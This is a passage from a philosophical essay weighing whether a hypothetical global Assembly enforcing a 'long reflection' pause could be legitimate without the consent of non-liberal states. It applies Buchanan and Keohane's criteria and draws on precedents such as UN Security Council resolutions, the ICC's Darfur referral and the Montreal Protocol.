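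There are two problems with relying on this. Christiano wants the consenting states to be highly representative, and says that reasonably democratic states fully realise the idea. So on his account too, Kazanistan's consent counts for less than Norway's. He also leaves it to the community of states to judge whether a refusal is reasonable. Scientists can report an overwhelming consensus about the climate, but there is none about revelation, and the governments judging Kazanistan's refusal would mostly have already accepted the premise it rejects.

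Christiano's argument against majority rule applies directly to Kazanistan's fear. He considers a treaty between China and Vietnam decided by a majority of their combined populations. Such a vote would treat persons equally but let the Chinese determine Vietnam's laws. Giving each state one vote avoids that result, but it ignores population and can still impose rules that do not fit a society's legal traditions. If consent is required, each political community decides how to reconcile a new commitment with the ones it already has.

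Karlsson Schaffer has another reply that does not depend on representation. Buchanan and Keohane complain that the Pedigree View makes no moral demands on states. He answers that a consent rule makes substantial demands, since it forbids states to treat an institution as legitimate when it overrides those who have not agreed. He cites the UN's sanctions and interventions to show how much this would rule out, and describes consent as a buffer against politics in which the strong do as they please. He also argues that a state can be a moral agent without deserving respect whatever it does. Human rights campaigners assume as much when they blame governments for torture. This seems right, but the consent rule would still protect tyrants, which Buchanan and Keohane refuse to accept.

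The philosopher Eric Schliesser, whose Crooked Timber post accuses MacAskill of neglecting conscience, offers a different reason for requiring consent. He complains that MacAskill and the movement around him presume to act as humanity's partial legislator, although neither the living nor future people have authorised them. This goes too far as a complaint about a book, since MacAskill is trying to persuade people and, as Schliesser grants, proposes nothing illegal. It applies much better to an Assembly that issues rules, because the member states have authorised it to do so but Kazanistan has not.

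Schliesser takes from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas the idea that people's basic interest is in not being forced to embrace, or become implicated in, ends they find repugnant. On this view, consent protects conscience, whether or not it also transfers authority. Kazanistan's believers could observe the pause without endorsing anything. But if a settlement required them to contribute resources to creating digital minds, they would be taking part in something their scholars think monstrous, however good the Assembly's procedure was.

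### Authority without agreement

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international law can have some legitimacy even if it is neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. He applies Raz's service conception of authority to states. Governments know little about people in other countries and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens. A body that is somewhat less biased can therefore improve how states treat foreigners, even if its procedures are far from ideal.

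On this account, the bar for legitimacy may be quite low because the alternative is so poor. Lefkowitz treats the Complex Standard as a set of visible signs that officials are trying in good faith to work out what justice requires. An institution that persistently violated basic rights, or hid its workings, would give its subjects no reason to trust its judgment over their own. He thinks states have a duty to defer to an institution that meets the standard, even in some cases where they believe a rule is mistaken. They owe this duty to the people they would otherwise treat unjustly, not to the institution.

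Christiano accepts that results can ground some authority, but calls it weaker and more tenuous because people disagree about what the results will be. He also offers a counterexample to Raz's test, adapted from Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he is less able than the committed Nazi who would otherwise run it. To keep the post, he must treat Nazi orders as binding. This lets him act better on his own reasons, since production slows down, but the Nazis still have no authority over him. Lefkowitz could fairly reply that his own argument requires an institution that judges justice better than its subjects do, which nobody would claim of the Nazis. But this reply shows that his argument depends heavily on how well the institution judges.

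The argument becomes less useful to the Assembly here. Governments plausibly underrate the interests of foreigners, so an international body can correct a known bias. But nobody knows in which direction Kazanistan's scholars err about the purpose of life, if they err at all, and the Assembly's members have their own biases on the subject. Lefkowitz's argument would support a duty to defer to the Assembly on whether an asteroid mine harms other peoples, but not on whether those peoples should fill the galaxy with digital minds.

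Lefkowitz also gives Kazanistan an argument that does not depend on the value of its consent. Kant held that people who cannot avoid interacting must submit to a common legal order to treat one another justly. Lefkowitz argues conversely that people who can treat each other justly by limiting their interactions have no duty to submit to common rules. He thinks this is the deepest objection to global democracy, which might make a state a permanent minority for no good reason. At present, in his view, the common rules that states must accept are mostly those that keep them independent of each other, such as bans on aggression and intervention, and rules assigning responsibility for cross-border pollution.

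Kazanistan cannot avoid interacting with others over the stars, because there is only one set of them. On Lefkowitz's reasoning, it therefore has a duty to accept some common rule about claiming them, whether or not it signed anything. Ord's conciliation, with its separate shares, would be a familiar kind of rule. The access rule is much harder to defend in this way, because what people read in Kazanistan does not set back the interests of anyone in Norway. A defender of access would have to appeal to the interests of Kazanistan's own residents.

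### Laws for every member of the United Nations

The UN Security Council has already made rules for states that had no vote on them. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, *Resolution 1373 (2001)* required all states to prevent and criminalize the financing of terrorism. The Council also set up a committee to monitor what states did and called on them to report within 90 days (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001). In April 2004, *Resolution 1540 (2004)* required all states to adopt and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors.

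Both resolutions obliged governments to change their domestic law, so they belong at the level of compliance, as does the Assembly's access rule. The Council adopted both under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding measures against threats to peace. According to a briefing by Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, the Council could lay down binding rules in Resolution 1540 because it had declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace and security.

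A defender of the Pedigree View can appeal to consent, since every member of the United Nations accepted the Charter and so agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. This reasoning is legally sound, but the consent is extremely general. States that joined in 1945 or at independence agreed to a body that would respond to threats, and probably few of them imagined it writing criminal law for the whole world. Buchanan and Keohane's point about delegation applies fully here, because the link between what a people once accepted and what officials later decide has become very weak.

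The negotiations would not pass Christiano's test of fairness either. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, an American draft circulated for months among the five permanent members, who hold vetoes, before the ten elected members or the public could debate it. The other 176 UN members at the time had no vote. The case for the resolution has to rest largely on its merits. Nearly every government has reason to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists, and one state with lax laws can endanger all the others.

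The Council could do the same for the Assembly's pause, declaring that irreversible claims in space threaten international peace and ordering all states to refrain from making them. Kazanistan, as a member of the United Nations, would then have a legal duty to observe the pause without having joined the Assembly. But each permanent member could veto enforcement against itself, and the permanent members include the states most likely to be capable of settling space. The pause would therefore be legally valid but would mainly restrain the countries that posed the least danger to it.

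### Sudan and the International Criminal Court

Sudan came under the jurisdiction of a court that it had declined to join. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty that Sudan signed in 2000 but never ratified. In March 2005 the Security Council nevertheless referred the atrocities in Darfur to the Court in Resolution 1593, and ordered Sudan's government to cooperate. Eleven members voted in favour, and Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstained. The Court issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010, but his government rejected the Court's jurisdiction, and he was still free when the army overthrew him in 2019. In October 2025 the Court convicted a militia leader, Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, of crimes in Darfur.

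The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction in Sudan again has a legal basis in state consent. Sudan accepted the Security Council's powers when it joined the United Nations in 1956, and the Rome Statute lets the Council refer situations in countries that are not parties to it. But decades after giving that general consent, Sudan specifically refused to consent to the court. Someone who values consent because it gives a people a voice in the rules it lives under can hardly accept that joining the United Nations settled the matter.

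Most people who approve of the Darfur referral probably do so for another reason. The government that refused consent was the one whose forces stood accused, and its refusal deserves no more weight than that of the democracy waging an unjust war in Buchanan and Keohane's example. The people of Darfur had not consented to their treatment either. This justification is good, but it does not extend to Kazanistan, which has done nothing comparable. Anyone who cites Sudan to show that a global body may rule a state against its will has to explain what wrong that state has committed. Breaking the pause might qualify, but declining to accept a philosophical conclusion would not.

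The referral also supports Karlsson Schaffer's doubts about weak states. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the Court, and each can veto a referral of its own conduct. Under Resolution 1593, when a non-party state other than Sudan sent personnel there on authorised operations, only that state had jurisdiction over them. The consent requirement therefore kept protecting powerful states after it stopped protecting Sudan. Weak states may still do better inside such institutions than outside them, but the Security Council is poor evidence for this, because a permanent member can block any majority they assemble there.

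### A body that no state can leave

In both cases, consent to the UN Charter supports the legal argument but gives very little support to the moral one, partly because states cannot easily withdraw it. Christiano notes that the Charter is very hard, if not impossible, to leave, and that states may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only for very good reasons. He sees a natural progression from such treaties to denying states the right to refuse, for bad reasons, agreements that serve mandatory aims.

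The Assembly would be harder to leave than either. Kazanistan could withdraw its delegates, or never send any, but it would still live in whatever future the settlement produced. Much of the value of consent depends on being able to leave. A government that can leave has some power over what the others decide, and it can test whether another approach works better. If the Assembly's members decided how everything within reach was used, Kazanistan would have nowhere to try another approach.

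Lefkowitz's use of Kant supports the view that consent does not matter to whether there should be a common rule, since it makes little sense to ask for agreement to something nobody can escape. It leaves open how people should make the rule, and the same facts that deprive Kazanistan of a right to stay out give it a stronger claim to a say in the rule's contents. Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, takes a broadly similar position on international law. She denies that consent gives the law its authority, but argues that it has a role in legitimacy for democratic reasons. Buchanan and Keohane's standard counts only the consent of democracies, so under it Kazanistan's say would have to come from something other than consent.

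They also have trouble with the consent they do count when a decision is inescapable, because they require democracies to keep consenting, and a state can do this only while it could still withdraw. The pause could meet this requirement if the treaty lapsed every ten years unless its members renewed it. A settlement that permanently committed distant resources could not, since a later parliament in Norway would have no more power to withdraw from it than Kazanistan's government had to refuse it. Any consent would have to come before the settlement took effect, from people who would live with only its earliest consequences.

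## Minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity

Kazanistan's consent does not count under the Complex Standard, but the Assembly's treatment of Kazanistan might matter. The standard's second part has three criteria for an institution's conduct, which apply regardless of who agreed to create it. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit means that it provides goods that no feasible and acceptable alternative would provide significantly better. Institutional integrity means that its conduct does not grossly depart from its announced goals and procedures.

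Buchanan and Keohane call these criteria "counting principles", a term they borrow from Rawls. The more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully it satisfies each, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An Assembly with a spotless human rights record but careless procedures would have a weaker claim than one with the same record and careful procedures, though it would still have a claim.

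The criteria are also presumptive, so an institution might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. Buchanan and Keohane have in mind a case where no other feasible institution could do the job, having none would be bad enough to justify an exception, and there is reason to believe the institution has the resources and political will to correct its fault. A body that lacked integrity might qualify if it gave important protection to basic rights and the alternatives were worse, but success in freeing trade would not excuse a body that abused human rights.

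This exception is risky in the Assembly's case. Advocates of a long reflection think the alternative may be extinction or permanent tyranny, so the Assembly's officials could always claim that their circumstances are extraordinary. If high stakes were enough to justify the exception, the criteria would never restrain them. The requirement that the institution be able and willing to correct itself is a better safeguard, because officials who cite the same emergency every decade to excuse the same fault give good evidence that they do not intend to correct it.

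### Rights the Assembly must not keep violating

Buchanan and Keohane's standard of minimal moral acceptability rests on an account of rights they take from Raz. To show that something is a right, one identifies an interest, argues that it matters enough to impose duties on others, explains why they owe those duties to the right-holder, and shows that the interest will be much safer if they fulfil them. Human rights are the rights whose duties give especially important protection to basic human interests against the standard threats of the time.

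Those threats change as societies do. Everyone has always had an interest in physical security, but once a society has police and courts, officials can imprison or kill people by legal means, so protecting that interest also requires due process and equality before the law. The Assembly could also create threats. If it used AI systems to watch for breaches of the pause, people everywhere might need protection against being falsely accused because of the systems' errors, and the Assembly would then have to respect more rights.

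Theorists who hold this view disagree about the full list of human rights. Buchanan and Keohane rely on three that all of them accept: physical security, subsistence, and liberty, which covers at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations. They think a longer list would be hard to justify now, though they expect institutions to meet higher standards as people become clearer about what human rights include.

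An institution meets the requirement if it does not violate these rights, even if it does not promote them. Buchanan and Keohane call it "duty dumping" to assign a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. If a government enslaved a minority and the Assembly had no programme for freeing them, critics would have to show that the Assembly had a duty to free them before calling it illegitimate on this ground.

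Deliberating violates nobody's physical security, so the danger lies in enforcement. The UN's sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s did enough harm that the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, partly to prevent malnutrition. If the Assembly's members cut off a state for breaking the pause, and kept it cut off while its people went hungry, they would violate the right to subsistence of people who probably had no part in the breach. This criterion therefore limits how the Assembly may enforce even its most defensible rule.

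Stocker asks what would follow if people could reach the long reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious machines. Buchanan and Keohane's list covers human beings, but an account that derives rights from interests could extend to anything that has interests. Whether machines have interests is one of the questions the Assembly would be trying to answer. The Assembly could therefore pass the test of minimal moral acceptability in its early years and later discover that it had been committing a serious injustice throughout.

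### Seats for abusive governments

Minimal moral acceptability applies to the institution, not to each of its members. It does not exclude Kazanistan, which respects basic rights anyway, and by itself it does not exclude a junta either. Many people would find this too lenient, and the history of the UN's human rights bodies helps to explain why.

The UN Commission on Human Rights had 53 members, elected from slates that regional groups put forward. In 2003 Libya, then under Muammar Gaddafi, chaired it. In March 2005 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, proposed replacing the Commission with a smaller council whose members would each need two-thirds of the votes in the UN General Assembly. The Human Rights Council, created in 2006, has 47 members, who need only an absolute majority. China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia all won seats in its first election. But the General Assembly can suspend a member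 for gross and systematic human rights violations, and it suspended Libya in 2011 and Russia in 2022.

Buchanan and Keohane mention the Commission under comparative benefit, not minimal moral acceptability. They cite it as an institution that remains less effective than it could be, which suggests that the people in charge are incompetent or not serious about the job. This seems the right place for it. The Commission was not itself torturing anyone when Libya took the chair, but a body cannot credibly judge governments while the worst of them help judge their own conduct.

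The objection to giving an abusive government a seat in the Assembly therefore depends on what the seat is for. A pause works better if it includes every state able to break it, however brutal, just as an arms treaty is of little use if it includes only peaceful countries. But in the deliberation, a junta's delegates would claim to report the values of people they do not allow to speak. It might be sensible to give such governments a vote on the terms of the pause and to hear from their people through exiles, religious bodies and other groups. Kazanistan would have no grounds of its own to object to either arrangement, because its government consults its people and has no record of such abuse.

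### What good the Assembly provides

Comparative benefit matters most in Buchanan and Keohane's argument, because they base an institution's right to rule on the goods it provides. An institution's legitimacy comes into question if an alternative would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, is not too burdensome to adopt, and is itself morally acceptable. A slightly better alternative would not be enough, since they also value stability.

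The Assembly would offer two benefits, and the alternatives to it differ for each. One is protection against anyone seizing control of the future while others are still thinking about it. The other is better values, so that humanity ends up with a sounder idea of what to do with the future than it would otherwise have.

The Assembly looks best when compared with having no deliberation and no pause, in which case states would race for resources. A stronger alternative is a treaty that only bans irreversible steps. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it created no body to decide what counts as a breach, and any party may leave on a year's notice. The Assembly could improve on it by ruling on disputed cases such as the asteroid mine, and by giving the parties some reason to expect the pause to end. An indefinite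 ban with no stated purpose would be hard to justify to the people living under it.

Even a reflection with a purpose would require sacrifices. Stocker points out that it may be best for all the people who will ever live and still bad for many who live through it, since they would give up gains from new technology for the sake of distant strangers. A reflection of ten thousand years would span about 500 generations. He quotes Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who asked whether the living should serve as caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on.

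Buchanan and Keohane do not say whether benefits to future people count. If they count in full, future people are so numerous that almost any chance of improving the distant future would outweigh any burden on people now, and the Assembly would beat nearly every rival before anyone had checked how well it worked. It would be safer to ask the Assembly to show a benefit to people alive while it operates. Protection from a ruinous race meets this demand, but better values for people in the year 12,000 do not.

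### Whether liberal politics already does the reflecting

*Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, is the most direct challenge to the Assembly's usefulness. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, including one with advanced AI and settlements in space. They call the long reflection "faint-hearted" liberalism, meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but may turn out illiberal in practice.

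Their main reason is that liberal societies grow economically, and growth changes them radically. At 3 per cent a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. To spend those two centuries preparing for such a change, a society would have to prevent it in the meantime by blocking even modest growth. They ask whether a long reflection would therefore need bans on space settlement and AI development.

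Goldstein and Salib also suggest that liberal societies have been conducting a long reflection for centuries. Citizens dispute values in public, elections and markets reflect the results, and people revise their conclusions. Voters in a democracy don't have to identify the best policy in advance, because they need only notice that things are going badly and remove the government. If the reflection is already under way, Goldstein and Salib do not see what new process its supporters are proposing.

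Neither Ord nor MacAskill seems to have answered the paper in print, but what they and others had already said answers part of the growth argument. Ord expected ordinary life and progress to continue during the reflection, and MichaelA's version prevents only acts that might be major and irreversible mistakes. The Assembly's pause follows that narrower idea, and an economy can grow a great deal without permanent claims on other star systems. Goldstein and Salib could reply that somebody still has to decide which innovations are irreversible, and that advanced AI is the obvious candidate. A pause that left AI alone might protect very little, while one that included it would be close to the ban they fear. This is a serious problem for the design of the pause, but it does not show that every pause must stop growth.

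Their argument from error correction is weaker here because elections correct only the errors that people can still reverse, and the pause covers the others. For example, voters can remove a government that has made a mistake, but they cannot recall ships that have left for another galaxy.

Goldstein and Salib also defend institutions that Kazanistan does not have. They see no obvious route from advanced AI to a single dominant power if the technology emerges in liberal democracies, because elections, the separation of powers and individual rights would stand in the way. None of these protections exists between states. Norwegians, for example, cannot vote out a foreign government that has claimed a star. Goldstein and Salib's own sketch of a good future includes basic rules that large regions of space have agreed to so that they can deal with each other peacefully. Ordinary politics inside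 liberal countries does not provide those rules, and the pause would be an early version of them.

Goldstein and Salib would instead divide space into clear property rights of moderate size, even on a first-come basis, and let trade move resources to the people who value them most. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today. This works if owners are willing to sell. A government that holds a galaxy in order to fill it with worshippers, or with happy digital minds, may not sell at any price. Goldstein and Salib answer that even rivals who each want everything can gain by specialising, with one researching propulsion, say, and the other computing. That would give both more resources, but would not much change whose values governed the result.

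They acknowledge that they measure welfare by whether people get what they prefer, and that lock-in looks more worrying on theories that base welfare on particular goods such as friendship or art. Kazanistan's doctrine is such a theory. So the comparison that favours liberal institutions already depends on a view of the good that Kazanistan rejects, much as the Assembly's claim to offer better values does.

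Ordinary politics is therefore a poor substitute for the pause as a source of protection. It is a strong competitor as a source of better values within liberal states, where the Assembly might add little to what universities, newspapers and elections already do. The Assembly would add more for people elsewhere, because if the reflection is simply a continuation of liberal politics, the people of Kazanistan can watch it but not take part.

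### Regional deliberations and an answer from a machine

Kazanistan might prefer several deliberations to one. Stocker offers an argument that would support this, though he uses it against the long reflection as a whole. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he suggests that values can be worth choosing for their own sake and still be incompatible. Classical and Christian ideals have shaped the same civilisation for two thousand years without anyone reconciling them, and within the classical world Athens and Sparta pursued conflicting goods. If he is right, there may be no single answer for the Assembly to find, and peoples would lose nothing by working out their own traditions separately.

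If there is a common answer, societies that deliberate separately lose the help of outsiders in finding it. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and Stocker doubts that the philosophers of a long reflection would be any better at seeing past their own society's assumptions. He means this as an objection, but it is also a reason to mix societies that depend on different things. A Muslim jurist may notice assumptions that every liberal in the room shares, and a liberal is at least as likely to notice assumptions that the jurists share.

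A common pause with regional deliberations under it is therefore a serious alternative to the Assembly. It would take little to set up, it violates nobody's rights, and Kazanistan would probably accept it. It would not answer questions that arise between regions, such as how to divide distant resources or when to end the pause, and the Assembly's claim to comparative benefit is strongest on those questions. The Assembly's advantage over regional bodies in deliberating about the purpose of human life is speculative.

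An AI system might offer an answer much sooner than any human institution. Goldstein and Salib argue that if its verdicts were very different from what people believe, either society would have to obey them, which is illiberal, or the system would have to defend its proposals in public like anyone else. They doubt the second option would have much effect, because the system might not persuade people. Stocker adds that building the system would raise many of the questions people wanted it to answer.

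Comparative benefit gives a further reason to doubt that the machine should replace the Assembly. Someone would have to show that its answer is better than the one the Assembly would reach. The machine's record on other subjects might be some evidence, but people cannot check an answer about ultimate value against an observation, as they can a weather forecast. Unless they took the answer on trust, they would have to examine the arguments for it, and if they did that across many countries they would be doing the Assembly's work. The machine is more plausible as a contributor to the deliberation than as a replacement for it.

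### A benefit that some people cannot recognise

The claim that the Assembly would provide better values is circular when addressed to Kazanistan. If "better" means better by the standards people would hold after reflecting, the claim assumes that reflection is a good judge, which Kazanistan denies. If it means better by Kazanistan's current standards, any change in its basic values is a loss. Better values are a benefit only to those who think their own could be improved. A Norwegian who suspects she is wrong about something important can look forward to finding out, but a believer who is sure of the ends of life expects only the risk that his grandchildren will be persuaded to abandon them.

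MacAskill's argument from past moral error still has some force. Kazanistan's scholars can agree that earlier believers did terrible things with a clear conscience. They will probably say that those people misunderstood revelation, but in saying so they concede that interpreters are fallible. They may well want help in applying fixed ends to new cases. No earlier jurist had to decide whether the duty of charity extends to digital minds, and the Assembly's work on what such minds can feel would be useful even to people who had no intention of revising their faith.

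Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard that people could use from many moral standpoints, so the Assembly should not rest its case to Kazanistan on better values in the full sense. It can offer protection, which may be enough on its own, and perhaps help with applying values that Kazanistan already holds.

### When a pause is worth having

An example with invented numbers shows when it would be enough. Suppose a state gives a value of 1 to a future in which its own way of life prevails and 0 to one in which a rival locks in its own values. The state values the pause at 0.6, because its people can go on living as they think right but cannot yet spread their way of life to the stars.

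If there is no pause and one side eventually prevails, the state's expected value equals its chance of prevailing, because it values its own victory at 1 and a rival's at 0. The pause therefore benefits the state whenever the value it places on the pause exceeds that chance. If it values the pause at 0.6, a state with a 10 per cent chance gains 0.5, and one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.1.

Another state might value the pause at only 0.2, perhaps because it believes it has a duty to spread its way of life without delay. It still gains from the pause if its chance of prevailing is 10 per cent, but loses if that chance is 30 per cent.

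| Chance of prevailing without a pause | Gain from a pause valued at 0.6 | Gain from a pause valued at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 70% | −0.1 | −0.5 |

In this example, a state can be certain of its values and still benefit from the pause. A state that hoped to learn something might value the pause at 0.8 rather than 0.6, but a state that expected to learn nothing could still value it well above its chance of winning. Kazanistan is small and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of imposing its values on the galaxy, so it would gain from the pause even if it valued it at only 0.05. The exception is a government that believes God has promised it victory. It would put its chance close to 1 and see no benefit in any pause. Rawls's Kazanistan does not seek conquest, so it is unlikely to reason this way.

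The example assumes that the pause holds, which Stocker doubts. The state that values the pause at 0.6 has a 30 per cent chance of prevailing in an open race, but only a 10 per cent chance if it waits and a rival cheats. If the pause is as likely to hold as not, waiting is worth half of 0.6 plus half of 0.1, or 0.35, which is still better than the 0.3 from racing. If the chance that the pause holds falls below 40 per cent, racing is better. Enforcement is therefore part of the benefit, and an Assembly that could not make its rule credible would fail this criterion even if every state wanted the rule.

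The example leaves out the possibility that a race ends in a war that everyone loses. Including it would lower the value of racing and make the pause more attractive in every row of the table.

The settlement gives a different result. Kazanistan would value a single plan it rejects at 0, the same as a rival's victory, but it might value its share under Ord's conciliation more than the pause itself.

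### Why some states may lose

A state that expects to win the race loses by the pause, but this does not show that the Assembly fails the comparative benefit criterion. Buchanan and Keohane compare the benefits an institution provides with those of the alternatives, and they do not require every state to come out ahead. If they did, the strongest state would have the veto that they deny to tyrannies.

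The arithmetic also limits how many states can lose. Only one way of life can prevail over all the others, so the states' chances of prevailing cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If every state values the pause at 0.6, a state loses by it only if its chance is above 60 per cent, and at most one state can be in that position. If every state values it at 0.2, at most four can lose. The rest gain, however many there are. But states' estimates of their own chances can add up to more than 100 per cent. Two rivals that value the pause at 0.6 may each believe they have a 70 per cent chance, and both will then refuse a pause that would have benefited at least one of them.

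Moreover, the likely winner gives up a chance to decide everyone else's future, and other peoples have no obvious duty to compensate it for that. The problem is practical, since the state with the most to lose from the pause is also the one best able to break it, and appeals to legitimacy will not stop it.

This reasoning does not extend to the access rule, under which Kazanistan would lose some control over its domestic affairs rather than an advantage over others.

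### The ozone layer

Governments have already created an institution that can overrule a dissenting minority for the sake of a worldwide good. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and use of chemicals, such as CFCs, that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Its 198 parties include every member of the United Nations. IISD, an environmental research institute, reported in 2025 that the ozone layer was healing.

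Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The adjustment then passes if it has two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that the protocol treats as a special group and a majority of the other parties. The decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it. It binds all of them, and those that voted against it cannot opt out.

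The two-thirds majority once had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, according to an amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. This gave great influence to the rich countries that used most of the chemicals. The parties replaced this rule with the separate majorities so that neither developing nor developed countries, as a group, could outvote the other.

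The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Some were small. At Vienna in 1995, according to the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, they lowered one figure in the formula for HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent. In 2007, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records, they brought forward the date for phasing out HCFCs altogether. *The Montreal Protocol's Quiet Power (And What It Could Do Next)*, published by the climate nonprofit SilverLining, describes the parties as working by unanimous consensus. The power to bind a minority therefore seems to have mattered mainly as a threat, which gave reluctant governments a reason to bargain before anyone called a vote.

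The power exists because the parties agreed on what they were trying to achieve. Excess ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer and damages crops in Iran as in Sweden, and a government can measure the ozone above its own territory. Parties could disagree about how fast to move and who should pay, but the treaty's preamble already recorded that the problem was "scientifically established". A state that lost a vote on the rate of reduction still got more of something it wanted.

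The power is also narrow. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A party can withdraw on a year's notice once it has spent four years under the first limits. Nobody can read such a power into a treaty that does not contain it. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, contrasts Article 2(9) with the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, whose parties also meet regularly and share an aim. She reports the legal scholar Lukasz Gruszczynski's view that their meeting cannot impose binding rules, because the treaty does not clearly grant that power and consent to it cannot be implied.

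The Assembly's founders could copy much of this for the pause. The treaty would state the aim of keeping irreversible choices open, and the parties would vote on technical matters, such as whether an asteroid mine breaches it. The founders could require separate majorities of liberal and non-liberal states, as the protocol does with developing and developed ones. Buchanan and Keohane might object that this gives tyrannies a collective veto. But using that veto would take a majority of the non-liberal states, so no single dictator could block a decision, and Kazanistan would have a real part in applying the rule.

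They could not copy it for the settlement. Nobody can measure the purpose of human life, and a state that lost a vote about it would get less of what it wanted. The protocol also binds only its parties, who put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade in the chemicals. Those restrictions gave most governments a strong reason to join. Trade restrictions would be easier to defend for the pause than for access to Kazanistan's newspapers, because restricting rocket parts or advanced computer chips would at least bear on the activity being paused.

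### How the Assembly could betray its purpose

An institution lacks integrity, in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, if there is a pattern of egregious disparity between its performance and its own procedures or major goals. Their leading case is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, under which Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought humanitarian goods from 3,614. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. Buchanan and Keohane think the most damaging charge was that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the secretary-general's office followed the UN's own procedures for accountability.

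They give another example from the International Monetary Fund, which attaches conditions to its loans to governments in financial trouble. The political scientist Randall Stone found that in the 1990s it regularly relaxed those conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The Assembly could easily do the same. Its officials might rule that Kazanistan's asteroid mine is an irreversible step and that a similar mine belonging to a founding member is a research station. Each ruling might look reasonable on its own, and only the pattern would show that the pause applied to some states and not others.

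An institution also lacks integrity when its ordinary procedures predictably defeat the goals that justify it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the Security Council may fail in this way if its decision procedures prevent it from stopping large-scale violations of basic rights. The Assembly exists to keep questions of value open until people have had a chance to think about them, so closing those questions early would count against its integrity. It could do this by putting some doctrines beyond criticism, by relying on AI systems that one member had trained to favour that member's conclusions, or by defining the terms of debate so that arguments from revelation never reached the agenda and then reporting that no good argument of that kind had been made.

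The Assembly's least obvious risk is its power to enforce the pause. Goldstein and Salib note that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's well-known 2022 argument for the possibility of lock-in assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. An Assembly strong enough to stop every state from breaking the pause might become the first. Even if its officials were sincere, it would then have created the main condition for the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

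The Assembly might also never finish. Stocker wonders why anyone who had managed to bring all of humanity into a shared philosophical project would want to stop. The officials' salaries and authority would depend on the question remaining unanswered, and states doing well under the pause would have no reason to hurry them. If the founding treaty presented the pause as temporary, repeatedly extending it without a finding would betray the treaty, even though each extension kept the questions open.

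Kazanistan can make all of these charges without agreeing to anything about the good. It needs only the Assembly's founding treaty and a record of what the Assembly did to accuse it of hypocrisy by its own standards. Buchanan and Keohane add that integrity gives some assurance about the future that comparative benefit does not, because people who keep to their procedures now are more likely to remain reliable if the institution's goals change. The Assembly's goals probably would change over several decades of argument. If the members adopted a change openly, by the treaty's procedure, it would be a revision. If officials made the same change quietly while still citing the old purpose, and Kazanistan found out, it would be right to call the change a fraud.

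## Accountability, open information and outside critics

Kazanistan can accuse the Assembly of quietly changing its purpose only if it can find out what the Assembly has been doing. Its other possible charges also depend on information. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an embargo left people hungry or whether a simpler treaty would have worked as well, and the officials who know may prefer not to say. The third part of the Complex Standard, epistemic accountability for short, addresses this problem by requiring an institution to give outsiders the information they need to judge it and to let them contest its goals.

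### Accountable to whom

Buchanan and Keohane break accountability into three elements: standards that officials have to meet, information that lets others see whether they have met them, and penalties for failing to meet them. An institution needs all three to be accountable. Suppose the Assembly's treaty required the pause to apply equally to everyone, and the Assembly published all its rulings, but nobody could cut its budget or remove its officials. Kazanistan's lawyers could then prove favouritism without any consequences for the Assembly or its officials.

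An institution can also have all three elements and still answer to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries. It has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, and has to follow their interests wherever those donors agree. People affected by its projects have no comparable power over it. Making such a body more accountable in the same way might only entrench its faults. An Assembly that depended on money from a few rich democracies could end up much the same, with thorough auditors who checked only whether it served its donors' interests.

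At a minimum, officials should have to answer for whether the institution respects basic rights and delivers its benefits. Buchanan and Keohane call accountability narrow if it stops there and takes for granted who may judge the institution and by what standard. They think this is not enough because people reasonably disagree about what global institutions are for, and so about who should judge them and whose interests the judges should represent. A legitimate institution also lets people challenge and revise these terms of accountability.

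### Information that critics can use

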